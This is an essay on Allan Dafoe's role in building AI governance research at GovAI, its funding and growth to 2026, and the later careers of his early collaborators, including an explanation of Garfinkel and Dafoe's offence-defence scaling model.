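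In its annual report for 2025, GovAI (2026) says that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. The figure is encouraging, but GovAI chooses its fellows from a very large pool, and many of them might have entered the field anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show the fellowship's effect. GovAI only recently built its first comprehensive database of what its alumni went on to do, so Dafoe had no such database in 2020.

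The written work seems to have mattered too. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their papers. Dafoe and several colleagues wrote a guide to doing so. By GovAI's count, it had more than 14,000 views, compared with about 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference. GovAI also credits its windfall proposal with inspiring an initiative on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit.

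### Cooperative AI

Dafoe tried to start a second field at the end of 2020 with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which he wrote as first author with seven others, six of them at DeepMind. The paper covers situations, from merging on a motorway to arms control, in which people, organisations or machines could all benefit from cooperating but find it hard to. It proposes that AI researchers treat these as a single class of problem and build systems that can cooperate and help others to. As he had for AI governance, Dafoe published a list of open questions and used a workshop to gather people around them, in this case at NeurIPS. This time money followed quickly. GovAI reported that the paper had led to a $15 million foundation, about four times what GovAI itself raised in 2021. Dafoe co-founded it as the Cooperative AI Foundation.

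### The move to DeepMind and the break with Oxford

By 2021 Dafoe was informally advising Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and its co-founder Shane Legg. He told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that he joined the company because an insider understands its decisions better and can advise many more of the people who make them. He argued that in crises a great deal depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring, a lesson he had drawn from the nuclear negotiations. He also wanted to strengthen leaders he considered wise and careful about safety. Because he was praising his employers, his account is better evidence of his motives than of what DeepMind is like.

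GovAI could not remain part of Oxford after Dafoe took his new job. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, its status there depended on his holding both posts, which the university would not allow. GovAI had already considered setting up a non-profit, which would have less administration, and most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway.

Accounts differ on when GovAI became independent. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives June 2021, while GovAI's own list of updates dates its relaunch as a non-profit to 29 October 2021. The separation took several months, which may explain the difference. Dafoe was at first supposed to remain a co-leader, but by the end of the year he was President and Ben Garfinkel was acting director.

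One reader of GovAI's announcement objected to the original plan because an employee of an AI company would help lead an organization that studied how governments might regulate such companies. GovAI replied that staff would step back from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest, and that it aimed for a board on which no single group from industry, policy or academia held a majority. It also said that its policy work had been cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation, which is an odd reassurance because a critic could worry about that reluctance.

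The same discussion touched on GovAI's dependence on one funder and one community. GovAI did not accept money from private companies. A commenter welcomed this and suggested also requiring every board member to approve any funding from outside effective altruism. This rule would protect GovAI from companies' influence while tying it more closely to the effective altruism movement.

GovAI already had close ties to that movement. According to the forum entry, by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had granted GovAI nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of the listed money, though the entry leaves out some donors. The Centre for Effective Altruism was also GovAI's fiscal sponsor, meaning that it handled the new organisation's funds. When a reader asked about another donor, GovAI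 said that the donor wished to remain anonymous but was a non-profit funded from outside the AI industry.

Dafoe had warned against building an Island. GovAI was fairly well connected through its members at other universities, companies and think tanks, but its income was much less varied than its membership.

### GovAI in 2026

The organisation is now far larger than the one Dafoe ran. GovAI's latest annual report allows a comparison with 2019:

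| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main office | Oxford | London |
| Researchers | 7 | 17 |
| Fellows | 5 | 81 |
| Fellowship applications | over 250 | 18,000 |

The director's note in the same report gives the number of fellows as 74. On either count, places have become much harder to get, with more than 200 applications for each in 2025 compared with about 50 in 2019. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. Its funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

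The training has also become more varied. GovAI ran its first fellowship in Washington, DC, in October 2025, and gives "research scholars" year-long posts, some of which include time working in a government department or the OECD. For summer 2026, it added a fellowship track for people who want to work in operations, communications or fundraising rather than research.

Meanwhile, GovAI's research has moved closer to the product model. Its staff now advise AI companies on their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which risks a company will not accept. They also planned to study in 2026 how developers can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. This fits Dafoe's 2020 footnote, in which he expected written answers to matter more once the problems became concrete.

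In November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 staff, 26 of them in research posts. It also listed 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows, only ten more than in 2019. Under Dafoe, GovAI had a few researchers and a larger network around them, and since then it has grown mostly by adding staff.

### Dafoe's post at Google DeepMind

Dafoe is now one of those affiliates and does not sit on GovAI's board. The same page lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind. He previously led a Long-term Strategy and Governance Team there, according to his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Select Recorded Talks*, he gave his title in July 2024 as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance. He told 80,000 Hours that in that role he ran a "quite small" team that tested models for dangerous capabilities, advised on policy and tried to anticipate what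 more powerful AI would bring. Its work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's approach to managing extreme risks from its most capable models. It is unclear whether his duties changed when "Safety" in his title became "Strategy".

Demis Hassabis, whom Dafoe had joined DeepMind to advise, stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in early September Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models.

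There is no clear evidence that this reorganisation affected Dafoe's post. In 2025 he had described the responsibility teams as partners of his own team, which suggests they were separate. GovAI still described him as working at Google DeepMind two months after the planned move.

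## Six researchers who worked with him, and where they are in 2026

Dafoe argued in 2020 that most of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than the papers themselves, and much of it from what people learn by writing them. The careers of six early colleagues offer a rough test of this, but their success is hard to interpret because GovAI may have taught them what they needed or may have picked people who were already heading into the field.

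Five of the posts in this table come from GovAI's staff list of November 2026. Cihon's comes from an undated biography, TechCongress' *Peter Cihon*.

| Researcher | Main subject under Dafoe | Current post |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | Offence-defence balance | Executive Director, GovAI |
| Baobao Zhang | Public opinion | Associate Professor, Syracuse University |
| Toby Shevlane | Publication of AI research | Chief executive, Mantic |
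| Cullen O'Keefe | Windfall Clause | Director of Research, Institute for Law & AI |
| Peter Cihon | Technical standards | Senior Advisor, Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Markus Anderljung | Project management | Principal Researcher, GovAI |

### Ben Garfinkel and the offence-defence balance

Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, according to *Ben Garfinkel*, a profile by the Washington think tank CNAS. He considered a career in the philosophy of physics but began to doubt that it was useful or would get him a job. Around the same time, Dafoe was looking for research assistants. In *Fireside Chat*, a conversation with Anderljung, Garfinkel recalls a "fairly non-competitive process" because few people were interested. He spent about a year as an assistant while also working at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then moved to AI governance full time. He later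 began an Oxford doctorate in international relations because his only degree was in an unrelated subject.

His main paper with Dafoe, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), shows that the offence-defence balance can change when both sides simply invest more. This balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, given what each side invests. Scholars had mostly treated it as a fixed feature of an era's technology. On that view, if $3 million of attacking forces can just beat $1 million of defending forces, then $6 million should just beat $2 million.

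Their simplest model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has N flaws, and the two sides search for them independently. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until none are left. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, and neither exceeds N, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

A × (N − D) / N

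If a program has 10 flaws and both sides invest 0.1 units, the attacker can expect to find 0.099 zero days, because neither side finds many flaws. That number rises to 2.5 at 5 units each, then falls back to 0.099 at 9.9 units each, because the defender has found nearly all the flaws. Growing investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling.

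The chance that the attacker has any way in follows the same pattern. As an illustration not in the paper, suppose that each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of holding at least one unpatched flaw when p is 0.01, 94% when p is 0.5 and 9% when p is 0.99. The paper's own measure is the expected number of zero days.

By the same formula, an attacker who wants to expect one zero day must invest about 1.1 units if the defender invests 1, only 2 if the defender invests 5, and 10 if the defender invests 9. An attacker who invests 10 units finds every flaw in the program.

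Land invasions follow a similar logic. A defender who does not know where the attack will come has to spread troops along the whole border, while the attacker can mass them at a few points. In the paper's example, the border has 10 points, each point has room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. If each army has 1 unit in total, 0.8 units get through. That rises to 1.2 units when each army has 3, and falls to zero when each has 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe point to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940 by going through Belgium. France had left that part of the border uncovered partly because of the cost, so it might have fared better if both sides had had twice the resources.

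The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack. That looks doubtful in missile defence, where each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides double their missiles, twice as many hit the target. A defender could in theory fire enough interceptors to block every approach to a ship, but the interceptors would probably interfere with one another first. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure that drone swarms face the same problem, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

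For AI, the most important case is software that finds flaws automatically. In the model, better tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides, which suggests that attackers will gain first and defenders later. But the flaws found by automated tools may overlap more than those found by human searchers, and that overlap favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect ambiguous. They think defence wins in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

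Researchers still use the result. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), on the cyber defences of "trailing-edge" organisations, traces it to two facts: a fixed system has a limited number of flaws, and a defender must find all of them, while an attacker can use any that the defender missed. The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it, so an organisation that takes months to install a patch will get less protection than the model implies.

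Garfinkel was interested in effective altruism and longtermism before he joined Dafoe, and he had a job at one of the movement's main organisations, so he might have reached AI governance anyway. Still, the opening came early, few people took it up, and he had no training in politics. He later said he would advise his past self to check his email in case Dafoe was looking for assistants. He was crediting Dafoe with an opportunity, and the remark is little guide to what Dafoe taught him.

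Garfinkel judged his employer's priorities for himself. In the conversation with Anderljung, he said that perhaps one in five people working on the long-term future should focus on AI, and guessed that more than half already did. He was also uncomfortable that so many of the arguments for the work existed only as short blog posts, and he wanted someone to write up ideas at length, including Dafoe's thinking about structural risk. He has led GovAI since Dafoe left for DeepMind, first as acting director.

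### Baobao Zhang and public opinion

Zhang brought more relevant training, and working with Dafoe mostly gave her a new subject to apply it to. By the time she joined the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, she had two degrees from Yale, where Dafoe was teaching. She completed her doctorate there in 2020. The Maxwell School's page *Baobao Zhang* lists earlier research on the American welfare state, attitudes to climate change and survey methods.

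She spent the 2017–18 academic year at GovAI, where she began leading work on what the public and AI experts think about AI. The main product of that work was a survey of 2,000 Americans that she and Dafoe ran with the polling company YouGov. Because few people had studied the subject, they chose breadth over depth, asking about automation at work, international cooperation, which problems of AI governance mattered most, and whom people trusted to develop and regulate AI.

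Zhang discussed the implications for regulation in a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to GovAI's summary, an overwhelming majority of Americans wanted AI to be carefully managed, but they disagreed about the right rules for particular uses. Her three cases were police use of facial recognition, social media algorithms, and autonomous weapons. The findings are only moderately useful to legislators, because people can agree on "careful management" and still want different laws.

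Zhang and Dafoe also worked together on international conflict. With Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, they used survey experiments to study whether one state can provoke another into escalating a dispute, and explained provocation in terms of reputation and honour. Dafoe had worked on these subjects before he turned to AI, so his collaboration with Zhang rested partly on their shared methods and interests as political scientists.

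Baobao Zhang says she entered the field by joining the survey team, in a short Future of Life Institute interview titled *Baobao Zhang*, given while she was a doctoral student. She does not name Dafoe in it. She tells women considering AI policy that they can apply the skills they already have and learn quickly on the job, as she did. But in *How social science research can inform AI governance*, a talk to effective altruists, she recommends Dafoe's agenda to anyone who wants to know what questions GovAI studies. She also argues in the talk that social scientists are needed because companies and governments have begun to turn their many published AI principles into policy.

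### Toby Shevlane, from publication to forecasting

Shevlane joined GovAI as a researcher in 2019. His best-known paper with Dafoe is about whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can then fix it.

Many uses of AI have no equivalent fix. If researchers publish a better way to generate convincing fake text, for example, readers may become more suspicious, but nobody can issue a patch to stop the method. In the offence-defence model, the attacker keeps the advantage even after the defender knows how the method works. Shevlane and Dafoe offered a framework for judging such cases instead of a general rule for or against publication.

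In 2020 the two of them and Garfinkel wrote in the *Washington Post* about phone apps that would trace the contacts of people with COVID-19. Governments were considering these apps, and critics feared for privacy. The three argued for "structured transparency", which means designing a system so that each person can see only certain information, at certain times and in certain ways. They thought this would reduce, but not remove, the conflict between privacy and public health.

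Shevlane later worked at Google DeepMind, as Dafoe did, and was the lead author of *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), on how to test general-purpose AI systems for extreme risks. GovAI's profile of Jade Leung, another former colleague, lists the paper among her publications. The subject follows from Shevlane's earlier work, because a developer can't sensibly decide whether to release a model without knowing what harm someone could do with it.

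He then left to start a company. UKTN's *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that he founded the London company Mantic with Ben Day, who has a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. Mantic automates the work of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of estimating the probability of events. One of its example questions is whether Iran will close the Strait of Hormuz before 2027.

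Of the six, Shevlane overlapped most with Dafoe in subject and employer up to 2023. Successful training would produce that overlap, but a researcher who was already worried about AI misuse when he arrived might have taken the same path. Mantic is further from Dafoe's work, although Dafoe had also helped to run a forecasting survey.

### Cullen O'Keefe and Peter Cihon

O'Keefe was first author of the report on the Windfall Clause, the proposal that AI companies promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits. His five co-authors included Cihon, Garfinkel and Dafoe. The proposal relies on companies promising early, while such profits still look unlikely. A company that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of them gives up, on average, only a thousandth of what it promises. Dafoe had made a related point in his agenda, that it is easier to agree on sharing wealth before anyone knows who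 will own it.

The obvious weakness is that a company that won such profits would have a strong reason to escape the promise, and perhaps the power to do so. O'Keefe worked on this problem in a separate report, *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*. He warned that advanced AI could be so disruptive that an earlier agreement became useless or even harmful, and he proposed tools from legal theory for designing agreements that would work better under those conditions.

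By the end of 2020, O'Keefe was at OpenAI and still a GovAI affiliate. That year he wrote about how national security might influence the enforcement of competition law against AI companies, and about how companies could regulate themselves without breaking that law. His present employer, the Institute for Law & AI, continues this line of work. GovAI probably gave him problems to apply his legal knowledge to and colleagues who would help. He is unlikely to have learned law from Dafoe, who is a political scientist.

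Cihon studied institutions. In a 2019 report on technical standards, he examined two leading standards bodies, the ISO and the IEEE, and found that their efforts risked missing important policy aims, such as a culture of responsible deployment and the use of safety specifications in basic research. Leading AI laboratories shared these concerns but were, in GovAI's words, "conspicuously absent" from the process. Dafoe's own agenda had already recommended an international safety agency that would only set standards. Cihon also did most of the work on a submission about AI standards that GovAI made to the US government with the Future of Life Institute and groups at Berkeley and Cambridge.

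Cihon then worked with Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp on whether one central organisation or many should govern AI internationally. They used the history of other international regimes to identify the advantages and disadvantages of centralising. Dafoe co-wrote neither this paper nor the standards report, so his influence on Cihon is harder to see than his influence on Zhang or Shevlane.

Cihon later led policy on AI and cybersecurity at the code-sharing platform GitHub. He now leads industry partnerships and standards development at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. This work is very close to what he studied at GovAI. However, his TechCongress biography also lists a master's degree in technology policy from Cambridge and early-career research on internet access in South Asia, so technology policy was his field in any case. The biography mentions GovAI but not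 Dafoe.

### Markus Anderljung, from managing research to writing it

Dafoe hired Anderljung in 2018 as one of GovAI's first two project managers. Anderljung had been active in effective altruism since about 2011. He had studied the history and philosophy of science, worked for a few years as a management consultant, and run Effective Altruism Sweden for about a year. He told Garfinkel that he wanted an organisation that could use his skills in operations and recruitment, and that AI governance was one of several areas that seemed useful. He doesn't mention Dafoe in his account of how he got there.

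Much of his early work was recruiting, including for the fellowship, but he also began to write. In one paper, he, Dafoe and Aaron Tucker of Cornell University considered how machine learning that needed much less data would affect privacy, robustness, malicious use and competition between companies. He also worked with Dafoe on the guide for NeurIPS authors and on a later article assessing the conference's new requirement.

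Anderljung hoped that within a few years GovAI could give companies solid advice on questions such as what their publication norms should be or what internal mechanisms would keep them accountable to their own principles. In 2023 he was lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on managing risks to public safety from highly capable models, which it called "frontier AI". The word "frontier" also appears in the name of Google's Frontier Safety Framework and in Dafoe's job title, though this does not prove that either came from the paper.

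Anderljung is probably the best example of someone who became a researcher at GovAI. He arrived as a manager with no particular commitment to AI governance, though his concern for the long-term future came from elsewhere. Dafoe did not provide all of his training, however. The regulation paper appeared two years after Dafoe left for DeepMind, and by then Anderljung had worked in the field about as long as most people could have.

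### Jade Leung, Jeffrey Ding and Remco Zwetsloot

Leung, the other project manager of 2018, has held the most senior government posts of anyone from Dafoe's original group. She helped to found GovAI and headed its research and partnerships, so she contributed to its success as well as benefiting from it. She also wrote its first doctoral thesis. After leaving in 2020, she led governance work at OpenAI and then helped to set up the UK's AI Security Institute. She became its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that she would leave both roles at the end of the month, become the institute's vice-chair and advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Dafoe hoped that research would produce advisers whom decision-makers trust, and her career fits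 this hope best.

Ding became known at GovAI for a 2018 report on China's AI strategy, for which he built an index of countries' potential in AI. He also started a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, which had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. He and Dafoe studied what makes an asset "strategic", meaning that it deserves attention from the highest levels of the state. They hoped that a clearer answer would steer governments away from needlessly hostile industrial policies. He is now an assistant professor at George Washington University and sits on GovAI's board. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student at Yale when he and Dafoe published the article on structural risk. He had also compiled a GovAI reading list to help AI researchers and scholars of international relations learn each other's subjects. By 2020 he was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington,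 where he studied the supply of skilled workers for the American AI and chip industries.
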